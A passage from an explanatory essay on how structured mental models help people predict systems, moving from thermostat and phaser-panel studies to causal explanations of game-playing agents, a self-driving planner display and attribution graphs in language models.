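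Even a model that people have learned well may suit some tasks and not others. Bibby and Payne (1993), in *Internalizing and the Use Specificity of Device Knowledge*, gave people different instructions for a device based on the phaser panel. The instructions conveyed equivalent information, so in principle people could have worked out the same answers from any of them. But people with one set of instructions were quicker at one task, and people with another set were quicker at a different task. This difference persisted after people had memorised the instructions and put them away, and after considerable practice with the device. A model's usefulness therefore depends on how many steps an inference takes, as well as on what people can infer in principle. To keep those steps few, a designer has to know which questions people will ask.

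### An imaginary computer for beginners

Programming teachers have long used structured models of a machine that most of their students will never look inside. Du Boulay, O'Shea and Monk call such a model a notional machine in *The black box inside the glass box*. It is an idealised computer implied by the programming language the student is learning. For beginners, it should have a few parts that interact in easily understood ways, which a teacher can explain by analogy with something familiar.

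A common version treats each variable as a labelled box that holds one value. Consider a program with three instructions: put 3 in A, copy A into B, put 5 in A. A student can use the boxes to trace it line by line. Box A gets a 3, box B gets a copy of it, and then a 5 replaces the 3 in box A. Box B still holds 3, because the last instruction changed only box A. A beginner who thinks the second instruction makes A and B permanently equal will expect B to end up as 5. The boxes let the student predict the correct result without knowing anything about memory chips or the machine's actual instructions, just as an operator could fire the phasers without knowing how an accumulator stores energy.

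Picturing variables as boxes helps a student work out what value a variable will have, but not how long the program will take to run. In some languages, two names can refer to the same stored object, and a student who pictures separate boxes will then predict wrongly. *Notional Machines in Computing Education* (Fincher, Jeuring and colleagues, 2020) traced the idea of notional machines through the research literature and collected examples from experienced teachers. It documents how teachers use these models, but it isn't a controlled comparison like Kieras and Bovair's.

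### A wrong theory of the thermostat

People also invent models without being taught, and some of these work reasonably well despite being wrong. Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, interviewed Michigan residents and identified two theories of the thermostat. In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the temperature and switches the furnace on and off to keep the room near the chosen setting. Heating engineers consider this simplified but essentially correct. In the valve theory, the dial controls how much heat the furnace produces, as a tap controls the flow of water. Kempton estimates that 25% to 50% of Americans hold the valve theory.

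One of them was Bill, a well-educated man in his thirties, who compared the thermostat to a car's gas pedal. If he was cold, he might turn the dial up high to get a lot of hot air quickly, then turn it down. Turning the dial up high doesn't warm the air any faster if the furnace runs at a single rate. But Bill also reasoned, correctly, that the heat coming into the house has to equal the heat leaving it, which the feedback theory leaves out. Someone who thinks like Bill will conclude that a lower setting uses less fuel, which is true because a cooler house loses heat more slowly.

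Turning the dial up for a while can even be sensible. In a conference paper, Kempton points out that clothing and the surfaces that radiate heat may warm up more slowly than the air, so people can still feel cold when the air has reached the thermostat's setting. A temporarily higher setting makes up for this. People with the feedback theory would need to know about the slow-warming surfaces to do this, whereas people with the valve theory do it anyway. Kempton concludes that the valve theory may be "highly functional" for everyday decisions about the dial. It meets Kieras and Bovair's condition because people can infer from it what to do, and they are often right.

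The valve theory also has drawbacks. Someone who believes they have to balance the heat by hand will keep adjusting the dial. In automatic records from 26 New Jersey townhouses, Kempton found one household that changed the setting at least hourly whenever somebody was awake, within a range of 61 to 85°F. Kempton attributes this to the valve theory but hadn't interviewed the residents, and acknowledges that they may have just disagreed about the temperature. People's theories also don't fully determine how they use the thermostat. Bill thought that turning the heat up high would warm the house faster, but he sometimes chose a moderate setting and waited, as someone with the correct theory might, because he had a "Calvinist or Puritan feeling" that doing otherwise was sinful.

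## Causal models of how an AI agent chooses its actions

Kieras and Bovair could draw a diagram of the phaser bank because they had invented it. When an AI agent has learned by itself to play a game or drive a car, no such diagram exists, so researchers have to build one to show people. Several teams have started from structural causal models, a standard way of writing down what affects what.

### Variables, arrows and equations

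*Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) uses the example of a forest fire that either lightning or an arsonist's match could start. The model has a variable L for lightning, M for a lit match and F for fire. Each is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The model assumes background conditions such as dry wood and enough oxygen. The equation for F sets F = 1 if L = 1 or M = 1, and F = 0 otherwise. Because this equation uses L and M, an arrow runs from each to F.

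Setting L to 0 and leaving the other equations alone shows what would have happened without the lightning. The fire's equation becomes F = M, so the forest burns only if somebody lit the match. Dousing the forest sets F to 0 but doesn't change L, because no arrow runs from the fire to the lightning. A correlation between lightning and fires wouldn't show that the effect runs only one way.

The loan network already has this form, since its three formulas are the equations for unit A, unit B and the score. For most systems, though, someone has to choose the variables. Halpern and Pearl point out that two closely related models of the same event can imply different causes for it. They think people should then argue about which model represents the world better.

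### A model of a StarCraft II player

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) adapted these models to reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Their main example is an agent that plays StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build a base and an army to destroy the enemy. They reduced the game to four actions (building a supply depot, building barracks, training marines and attacking) and nine variables, such as the number of depots and the size of the army.

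An action influence model is a causal model in which each arrow belongs to an action and applies only when the agent takes that action. For example, army size depends on the numbers of depots and barracks, but only when the agent trains marines. If several actions affect a variable, it has a separate equation for each action.

People supply the variables and the arrows between them. While the agent trains, a computer records the state of the game before and after each action and fits equations that predict the later state from the earlier one. A record of the agent building a depot updates only the equation for building depots. The equations are approximate, but Madumal and colleagues argue that they are accurate enough to explain particular moves.

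Suppose the agent builds a supply depot and a viewer asks why it didn't build barracks. At that moment there are 12 workers, one depot, two barracks and 22 army units, and the agent has destroyed ten enemy units and seven buildings. The answer takes five steps.

1. Follow the arrows from the action that the agent took. Building a depot affects the number of depots, which affects the size of the army, which affects how many enemy units and buildings the agent destroys. The agent gets its reward for destroying them, so the chain ends there.
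2. Follow the arrows from the action that the viewer asked about. Building barracks affects the number of barracks, then the size of the army, then the same two rewards.
3. Use the equations to work out the conditions in which barracks would have been the right choice. These turn out to match the current state except that there are three depots instead of one.
4. Discard everything that is the same in both cases, which leaves only the number of depots.
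5. Put the result into a sentence: building a depot is more desirable because it gives more depots, and the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

The final sentence leaves out the numbers, so the viewer learns that the agent needs more depots but not that three would be enough. When a chain is long, the method keeps only the immediate effect of the action and the last step before the reward.

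### What viewers learned from it

Madumal and colleagues tested these explanations on 120 people in an early study of whether causal models help people understand such agents. Everyone watched clips of the agent playing against the game's built-in opponent. The researchers divided them evenly into four groups:

- One group saw only the video.
- Another could ask about the agent's actions, and received text and a graph naming a variable that the action was likely to increase.
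- A third could ask why the agent did or didn't take an action, and received the causal explanation with the relevant part of the graph.
- The last group received a more detailed causal explanation, which broke the actions into smaller ones.

After five clips, participants watched eight new ones and predicted the agent's next action in each. They scored two points for a correct answer and one for "I don't know". The group with the standard causal explanations averaged 10.90 out of 16, the group that heard about a single variable averaged 8.97 (p = 0.034), and the video group averaged 8.53 (p = 0.006). With no credit for "I don't know", the causal group got about 5.5 of the eight predictions right and the video group about 4.2. Participants did slightly worse on the half of the clips that required them to combine chains from different explanations.

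People who saw the causal explanations rated them 0.7 to 1 point higher on a five-point scale than the single-variable group rated theirs, for how complete, satisfying and sufficiently detailed they were. They could also predict the agent better, but they didn't report understanding it significantly better. Trust didn't differ significantly either. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more time with the agent to trust it, or that it may not be a trustworthy player.

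The video group received no explanation, so its lower score can't be used to tell whether the structure of the causal model mattered. The single-variable group is a better comparison because, like the causal group, it received text and a graph. But its explanations left out what each action was ultimately for, so the causal group still had more information. The group given detailed causal explanations had even more, but it averaged 10.20, no better than the group given the standard ones. This suggests that adding information doesn't automatically help, though groups of 30 are too small to rule out a modest effect.

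A second study by the same team found a weaker benefit. In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), 90 people each saw three scenarios, one without explanations, one with the original causal explanations and one with a new kind. In a battle scenario, people with the original explanations got about half of their predictions right, compared with 38% for people without explanations. In a rescue scenario the figures were 71% and 62%, and in a scenario where the participant worked with the agent, 50% and 46%. Only the difference in the battle scenario was statistically significant, and only on one of the team's two tests.

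The new explanations also named a later action that the current one would make possible, such as training marines to attack. The team had noticed that people often mention such actions when explaining the agent's behaviour in their own words. With these explanations, participants got 60% right in the battle, 80% in the rescue and 81% in the collaboration. The advantage over the original explanations was significant only in the collaboration, where participants had to choose their own next action to help the agent. Knowing what the agent was about to do would help them with that choice, whether or not the information came from a causal model.

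### Letting an algorithm draw the arrows

An action influence model is hard to use when dozens of units act at once, because no single action accounts for what happens. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) leaves actions off the arrows and uses an algorithm to find the arrows from recorded games. People still choose the variables, which for MicroRTS, a small strategy game used in research, were the numbers of each type of unit on each side.

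For each pair of variables, the algorithm estimates how much changing one would alter the other if the rest stayed the same. It draws an arrow if the middle 95% of its estimates are all positive or all negative. It can do this for a whole set of games or for a single moment. Arrows for a single moment also have a number showing the strength of the effect. In one example, an arrow runs from the agent's barracks to its ranged units, which attack from a distance, and a negative arrow runs from the ranged units to the enemy's heavy units. An observer can infer that the agent might use its barracks to produce ranged units against the enemy's heavy ones, which is what it did in the game.

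Zhang and colleagues asked eight experts, each with more than seven years' experience of strategy games, to predict what would happen a few steps later in a game. Each expert answered different questions with and without the graph for that moment. They got all eight answers right with the graph and four of eight without it. They could look back at earlier moments in the game only when they didn't have the graph. According to the main text, they could then also see SHAP values, although the appendix mentions only the game states. Neither condition simply had more information than the other, so this is a better comparison than testing the graph against no explanation.

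But the graph may have made some questions too easy. One asked which of the agent's units would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units. An expert could probably answer this by looking for arrows from the enemy's heavy units, without understanding the agent's strategy. Zhang and colleagues treat the result as exploratory because the study included only eight experts.

Even an expert was puzzled by a pair of negative arrows between the agent's heavy and ranged units, until the experimenter helped the expert see that they represented a trade-off, since producing more of one leaves less for the other. Those two arrows disappear from the graph of the games as a whole when the algorithm uses 99% of its estimates instead of 95%, so people may work hard to interpret a link that isn't well supported.

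### Pictures from a world model

Some agents learn a world model, which predicts how their surroundings will change after a given action, and use it to practise during training. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) adds a second model that works backwards. Given an action the user would have preferred and its result, this model generates a picture of the situation that would have come before. If the agent fails at a task, the user can compare this picture with the actual situation to see what would have had to be different.

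The researchers tested this with agents that made coffee in a simple game world. The recipes used odd ingredients such as lava, so participants couldn't rely on common sense. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had moved, blocked or removed an object, and participants had to identify the object and what had happened to it from 16 combinations. The 37 people who saw the generated pictures were right 64.9% of the time, compared with 26.5% for the 33 who didn't. Those who saw the pictures took about as long as the others, reported less mental effort, and were more satisfied and trusting.

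Both groups watched the same video and saw the same four snapshots from it, but only one group saw a generated picture beside each snapshot. Anyone who notices an object in the generated picture that is missing from the snapshot can identify the tampering without knowing how the agent works. Singh and colleagues had also deliberately trained each agent in one unchanging layout so that it would fail when something moved. The generated pictures would therefore largely have shown the original layout, which made the tampering unusually easy to identify. To find out whether people learned anything about the agent, researchers could show the control group ordinary pictures of the layout before the tampering. They could also ask both groups to predict what the agent would do after a new change, which Singh and colleagues didn't test.

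### The agent or its surroundings

The action influence model mostly describes the game. Its equation for building a depot predicts how many depots there will be afterwards, regardless of why the agent built one. To predict the agent's next action from the model, Madumal and colleagues had to assume that the agent would play well. Their predictions were right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II, but only about 57% for a simulated two-legged walker, whose continuous movements the method couldn't handle accurately.

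Suppose a flaw in training made an agent build depots whenever its army was in one corner of the map. The action influence model would still explain each depot as a way to destroy more enemies. In a follow-up paper, the team acknowledges that the original explanations show why an action would be a good idea, not why the agent chose it, so they add a small decision tree fitted to the agent's recorded choices. The tree could reveal the flaw if the army's location were one of its variables, but it would still only imitate the agent's choices without modelling its inner workings. Zhang and colleagues similarly describe their graphs as surrogates for the agent's behaviour that don't recover its internal reasoning, unlike models built from a network's own activity.

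Singh and colleagues train the backward world model on the agent's own experience, with the rewards removed. The model therefore learns which situations tend to come before an action, but not what the agent is trying to achieve.

A model of an agent's goals and surroundings may still be enough to predict what a competent agent will do, but people can't always infer the goal from an explanation of the agent's next action. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), 100 people tried to identify an agent's goal, such as eating dots or losing a life. The two explanation methods that focused on the agent's next action produced the fewest correct answers, 28.7% and 22.5%.

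Knowing an agent's goals and surroundings helps much less when the agent malfunctions, as tests of a self-driving car showed. Researchers from MIT and the car company Motional built CW-Net, a module inserted into the middle of a motion planner, the neural network that decides where the car should go. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the module learned from 130 million driving scenes to turn the planner's internal signals into concepts such as "close to cyclist". The last part of the planner must use these concepts to choose the car's path, and a display shows them to the driver. The explanation therefore describes a step in the modified planner's actual processing. The researchers trained the module to copy the original planner's decisions, and Momchil Tomov, a Motional engineer who worked on the study, puts the difference in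 driving performance at less than 1%.

*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes a test in which the car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The driver assumed the cone was the reason, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. The display showed that the planner was reacting to a stopped vehicle that wasn't there. A model of the car's goals and surroundings couldn't have suggested this, because there was no vehicle nearby.

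In another test, a backup safety system reliably stopped the car for a cyclist. The driver had reasonably concluded that the planner was responding to the cyclist, and became more careful around cyclists after the display showed that the backup system was braking instead. MIT News and Tomov disagree about whether the car had detected the cyclist properly, but agree that the backup system stopped it. The driver had been predicting correctly from a wrong mental model, much like the broker who thought that the bank rewarded long service. If the backup had failed, the driver could have been in danger.

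These road tests compare a driver's beliefs before and after seeing the display, not two groups of drivers. MIT News reports that explanations also significantly improved people's predictions in larger online studies using real driving situations from Las Vegas, but it gives no figures and doesn't describe what the comparison group saw. The driver in the road tests clearly benefited from new information about the planner's inner workings. It is less clear that a structured model was responsible, because the display showed which concepts were active but not how they combined to produce a path. In this respect it was more like the phaser panel's indicator lights than its block diagram.

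## Models of the processing inside language models

Mechanistic interpretability researchers look for the kind of connections that the display in Motional's test car left out. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines the field as studying a neural network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms people can understand. Its basic unit is the feature, a pattern of activity inside a network that stands for something people can name, such as a curve in a picture. A circuit is a set of features or components, along with their connections, that carries out one task. Researchers need circuits because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, features describe a network's activity piece by piece, but many behaviours come from pieces interacting across layers.

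In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a method for drawing such circuits in language models. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. The diagrams consist of named parts with causal links between them, so they are structured internal models of a real black box. They can be used to test the first two premises of the argument for such models, which are that a few parts can describe the system's inner organisation and that the description is true enough.

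### How researchers build the graph

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produce one new token at a time. Most are transformers, which contain two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between token positions. Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), made up of simple units called neurons, process the information at each position.

Individual neurons are hard to name because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One suspected reason is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept across many neurons. To separate the concepts, Ameisen and colleagues train a second network, called a transcoder, to reproduce the output of the MLPs from a very large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average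 of 235 active at each token. Many other researchers use sparse autoencoders, which are similar but reproduce the activity at one point in the model instead of the output of an MLP.

A transcoder's feature takes a weighted sum of the model's internal state at one layer. If the sum is above the feature's threshold, the feature is active at that value. Otherwise, it stays at zero. Each active feature then adds its own fixed pattern, multiplied by its activity, to the transcoder's estimates of the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. Training adjusts all these weights to minimise:

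loss = squared error of the estimates + λ × penalty for active features

The number λ sets how much fidelity the transcoder gives up to have fewer active features. The penalty on each feature levels off as its activity rises, so the total penalty depends mainly on how many features are active at once.

Substituting the features for the MLP neurons produces a replacement model. In a test on an 18-layer research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's for half of the prompts, after the researchers excluded prompts that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it. To study a single prompt, the researchers add back whatever the features failed to reproduce, as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret, and copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others. With these two corrections, the replacement gives exactly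 the same output as the original for that prompt. Since the corrections guarantee this match, it isn't evidence that the two models reach the output in the same way.

Researchers can now draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others while the model produced one output. The strength of an arrow is the activity of the feature it starts from, multiplied by the weight of the connection. In an invented example, a "Texas" feature has an activity of 3 and a connection weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, so its arrow has a strength of 1.5. A "capital" feature has an activity of 2 and a connection weight of 0.4, so its arrow adds 0.8, and "say Austin" receives 2.3 in total. Because the strengths of the arrows into a feature add up, researchers can see how much each one contributed.

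The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. A pruning program removes the nodes and arrows that least influence the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, and the smaller graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour. It often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows.

People then name the features by reading passages in which each one is active and checking which tokens it makes more likely. They also combine features that play the same role into a "supernode". In a prompt about a fictional National Digital Analytics Group, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter, D, mattered for the group's initials. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate this grouping but found no method that produced all the groups they needed.

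The graph describes the replacement model, so its arrows are only hypotheses about the original model. To test them, the researchers suppress or boost a group of features in the original model and check whether the other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues introduce the method with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then find the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences in its training data.

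In the simplified graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. "Texas" and "say a capital" both promote "say Austin", which leads to the output. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly changed "Texas". Suppressing "say a capital" led the model to complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

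The researchers then replaced Dallas with Oakland in the prompt, which produced a graph of the same shape, with "California" features in place of the "Texas" ones. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Swapping in places that weren't US states sometimes required activating the new features more strongly.

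The swap is better evidence than the suppressions because damaging a model in many places might stop it from producing "Austin", but very few changes would make it produce "Sacramento". Someone who had learned the groups in the graph could also have predicted the result without calculation, which is what intuitive understanding requires. However, some of the agreement between the graph and the tests is automatic, because the procedure prevents knock-on effects within the layers where the researchers intervene. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, which this restriction doesn't affect.

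The simplified graph also leaves out arrows that go directly from "Dallas" to "Austin" in the full graph. These show that the model used a shortcut as well as the two-step inference. Someone who learned just the simplified version would wrongly conclude that the model reached the answer only through "Texas". Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes like this for almost every prompt they investigated.

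The addition problem 36 + 59 shows how precise such predictions can be. Some of Haiku's features track the rough size of the sum, while others track its last digit. One group responds when the two numbers end in 6 and 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly indicates that the last digit will change and the tens will stay the same, but it isn't a reliable guide to the new digit.

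### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and they believe that even in these examples they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Premise 1 therefore holds for some behaviours but, so far, not for most. Pruning a graph to fewer parts makes it less complete. For one prompt involving an acronym, a graph of 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, where 1 would mean that the graph accounted for all the important inputs to its nodes. With 55 nodes the score was 0.70, and with 27 it was 0.58. Even 27 parts are far more than the five in Kieras and Bovair's phaser bank. The supernode diagrams are small enough to learn, but nobody knows how complete they are. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't measure this, because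 the diagrams omit necessary but dull parts, such as features that only indicate that a prompt is about mathematics.

Other omissions come from the method itself. The graphs take attention patterns as given, so they can't explain why the model drew on one part of the text and not another. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a passage mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph traces the model's next word, "Sally", to the earlier "Sally", but it omits the interesting part, which is that the model attended to that word because it had followed "Aunt". Similarly, when Haiku correctly picked 1945 from three dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that it had chosen option B but not how it had identified the right year.

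Error nodes can hide even more. When someone used scrambled spelling to ask for password-stealing software, the model refused, but nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were errors, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source. The graphs also leave out inactive features, which sometimes matter. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and familiar names switch them off. To explain why the model invented an answer, researchers need to know why those features were off, but they can include them in the graph only if they already suspect they matter.

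The names can also mislead. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active in all of them. Different features promote the word in different contexts, so a node called "say 'during'" in one graph may have no counterpart in another.

Whether premise 2 holds depends partly on how far through the model a prediction has to reach. Ameisen and colleagues compared the graphs' estimates of how strongly one feature influences another with the measured effect of suppressing the first feature. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is good but leaves many pairs in the wrong order. One layer after an intervention, the changes in the replacement model were fairly close to those in the original, but the errors grew considerably over later layers.

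Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, found a cause of error in graphs made with one common kind of sparse autoencoder. This kind keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring features, such as 16 out of 32,768, and sets the rest to zero. Removing one feature changed which features the next layer kept in 74% to 89% of cases, but the standard graph assumes that they stay the same. For one pair of layers in a small model, the standard graph's predictions had a median error of 0.739, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the error from predicting no change. Selecting the features again after the intervention reduced the error to 0.121. However, the corrected graph was worse than the standard one at predicting how the intervention would affect the model's choice between singular and plural verbs.

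Li's models were tiny, and Anthropic's transcoders use a separate threshold for each feature instead of keeping a fixed number of features, so the figures may not apply to Haiku. But the result still matters for judging these graphs, because one graph can describe the inside of a model more accurately than another and still predict the model's output less well.

### The case for explaining the whole system

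An attribution graph covers a single prompt, but Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that people need to understand how a trained system works as a whole. They describe most of explainable AI as a divide-and-conquer strategy, in which each method answers a narrow question, such as which inputs mattered for a decision. In their view, the separate answers don't explain the whole system, so people can't use them to anticipate what it will do in unfamiliar circumstances. They argue that this requires discovering the system's functional organisation, meaning which parts matter, what each does and how they work together. They recommend doing this as biologists do, by breaking a function into smaller ones, finding where the system carries out each of them, and intervening to check.

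CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text, classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. A feature attribution could have highlighted the label but not explained why CLIP relied on it. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Anyone who knows about these neurons can easily explain the mistake and predict similar ones.

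Kästner and Crook's main case study is a circuit for detecting curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier. The circuit spans five early layers and has about 50,000 parameters, but its discoverers could describe it in a few sentences. Simple edge filters combine into rough lines, then into lines and early curves, and finally into curves. The researchers used artificial images to check that the neurons responded to curves of any colour or fill, not just to particular curved objects. One of them then built a curve detector by setting the weights by hand to match this description, and it responded to images much as the trained circuit did. Kästner and Crook consider this a severe test, because the handmade version would probably have failed if the description had been wrong.

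These examples are good evidence that knowing about internal parts helps people predict a system, but weaker evidence that people need to understand the whole system. Predicting CLIP's mistake took one fact about one kind of neuron, and the curve circuit is a small part of InceptionV1. Kästner and Crook themselves accept that a fairly abstract description is sometimes enough and that feature attributions are adequate for some purposes.

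A better reason to want a complete model is that a partial one doesn't show where it stops applying. A person who knows how Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin can't tell from the graph whether the same features will determine the answer in a longer conversation, or whether another part of the model will override them. In one of Lindsey and colleagues' examples, circuits for complying with a harmful request competed with circuits for refusing it, so someone who knew about only one set would have badly misunderstood the process.

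### Whether a short description exists

It may be impossible to describe a large network both briefly and completely. A programmer can use fewer than 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights, which hold what it has learned about many kinds of objects and scenes. The code is short because what the network learned came from the training data. A complete description of the trained network would have to include this information, and a description with only a few parts would leave most of it out. On this view, people would do better to study how networks learn than to look for a compact account of what they have learned.

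In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a mathematical theory of training is emerging, and they compare it to mechanics in physics. The theory combines simplified cases that researchers can solve exactly with general laws about quantities such as a network's overall performance. They expect it to be simple and intuitive, and they leave the detailed study of particular networks to mechanistic interpretability, which they compare to biology. If they are right, training has a compact description. But users want to know what a given model will do with a given prompt, and a theory of averages can't predict that.

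Lindsey and colleagues' results partly support the pessimistic view. Their most consistent finding was that the model's mechanisms are complex, and they conclude that apparently only "an overwhelmingly large causal graph" can describe them faithfully. Kästner and Crook reply that researchers don't need to examine every parameter, since the same patterns recur many times in a network. InceptionV1, for example, has families of neurons that detect the same shape at different angles, and one description covers each family. They add that a description can be useful without specifying individual weights.

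The Dallas example suggests another reply, which is that a structured model can leave out much of what a network has learned and still help people predict what it will do, as long as they have the same information from elsewhere. Haiku's knowledge of geography may fill millions of weights, but one sentence can describe how it finds the state and then the capital. That sentence is useful because most readers already know some geography or can look it up. A short description like this won't help where the network has learned something false or something no person knows, which are also the cases where people most need an explanation.

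### A chip with known workings

Researchers may fail to find a short description of a system even when one exists. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and Commodore 64. Engineers understand this chip completely. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out using an arithmetic unit and a few small stores for numbers, then moves on to the next instruction. Electrical engineering students learn this cycle, and Jonas and Kording treated it as the description that a successful analysis should come close to.

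An earlier project had photographed the chip and mapped all 3,510 of its transistors and their connections, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it playing *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, record the state of every transistor and remove any they chose. An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, although physically there is only one. Removing transistors one at a time made no difference in 1,565 cases and stopped all three games in 1,560. Some of the others stopped only one game, because transistors carry out simple operations such as addition and a game fails if it needs the missing one. A researcher might have wrongly concluded that some transistors were specific to *Donkey Kong*. The analyses found real patterns, but none of them revealed the cycle of instructions.

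This result suggests that complete access to a system isn't enough to find a short description of it, even when one exists, as it does for the chip. The result therefore doesn't count against premise 1, but it does weaken one of Kästner and Crook's replies to their critics. They are more hopeful about neural networks than about brains partly because researchers know every connection in a network and can perform any experiment on it, but Jonas and Kording had the same advantages with the chip.

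The experiment is less damaging to methods that start from a hypothesis about what a part does. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between showing that a part matters and showing what it does. If researchers disable one component of an attention layer, later components may partly compensate, so the effect on the output depends on more than the disabled part. Hu and colleagues recommend first stating what operation a part performs, then predicting what should change and what should stay the same when researchers disturb it. Removing transistors to see which games stop doesn't meet this standard. The Dallas experiments come much closer, because researchers could predict from the graph that "Texas" would weaken and "say a capital" wouldn't.

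### Several circuits for one behaviour

More than one description of a network can pass such tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) documents this problem at every stage of the analysis. Several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour without error, and a single circuit could have more than one valid interpretation. The problem also arose when the researchers started with a proposed algorithm and looked for it in the network. Several algorithms matched the network's internal states perfectly, even when the researchers altered those states, and one algorithm could match several parts of the network's activity equally well.

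This can happen in the invented loan network if no applicant has missed a payment. Unit B, which measures doubt about the applicant's reliability, is then always zero, so a circuit made up of unit A alone reproduces every score. The circuit and the full network give different scores only when an applicant has both missed a payment and recently changed jobs, so until such a person applies, the bank's records give no reason to prefer one description over the other.

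The features that a sparse autoencoder finds also depend on its random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in those weights. In one case, using the language model Llama 3 8B and about 131,000 features, only 30% of the features appeared in both autoencoders. They found the same effect in three language models, though its size depended on the type of autoencoder. They conclude that a set of features is a useful way to divide up a model's activity, but that researchers shouldn't treat it as a complete list of what the model uses.

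The features that do reappear seem to be the important ones. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in a new autoencoder. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the model's activity and predict its output. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of wording. Groups of unstable features also tended to cover the same region of the model's activity in different autoencoders, though each autoencoder divided that region differently. This makes Paulo and Belrose's figure less worrying, since a graph that keeps only the most influential nodes should consist largely of stable features.

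In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) question whether a network has to have one correct division into parts. Biologists study the same animal as a set of organs, cells or molecules, and none of these divisions is the single correct one. Williams and colleagues would judge each way of dividing a network by how well it helps people understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene.

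That answer works when two descriptions differ only in their level of detail, because both can be true. It doesn't help the bank choose between its two circuits, which disagree about some applicants. Only new cases can settle that choice, so researchers need to test a structured model on inputs unlike the ones they used to build it. Testing doesn't help when rival algorithms make the same predictions everywhere. A person could use any of them to foresee what the system will do, but would learn a different reason for it from each, and intuitive understanding includes knowing the reasons.

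Hu and colleagues cite evidence that a circuit's algorithm can stay fairly constant during training and across model sizes, even when the components that carry it out change. If so, a description such as "find the state, then its capital" may be more reliable than a list of the features involved. It is also shorter and so easier for a person to use.

### Making the network simpler

Researchers can also change a network so that a short description fits it better. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, observe that ordinary training doesn't reward a model for using simple algorithms. They added a switch to each attention connection in existing language models, which turns the connection fully on or off, and then trained the models further. This training reduces the number of connections left on, as long as the model's error in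 predicting text stays below a set limit. If the error exceeds the limit, the training puts less weight on removing connections until the error falls back below it.

The sparse version of OLMo, a model with 7 billion parameters, used 0.44% of its attention connections, and the sparse version of the much smaller GPT-2 used 0.22%. Their prediction errors rose only slightly, from 2.25 to about 2.29 for OLMo and from 3.48 to about 3.50 for GPT-2. Draye and colleagues then looked for the smallest circuits that accounted for at least 90% of a model's preference for the right answer in simple tasks, such as copying a string of letters. In the sparse models, these circuits needed as few as a quarter of the attention components and a hundredth of the connections.

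Sparse models are the best reply to the claim that a trained network has no compact description, because they suggest that much of the complexity wasn't necessary. They also help with one of the gaps in attribution graphs. Researchers struggle to work out where an arrow came from when dozens of attention components contribute to it, but in a sparse model only a few do.

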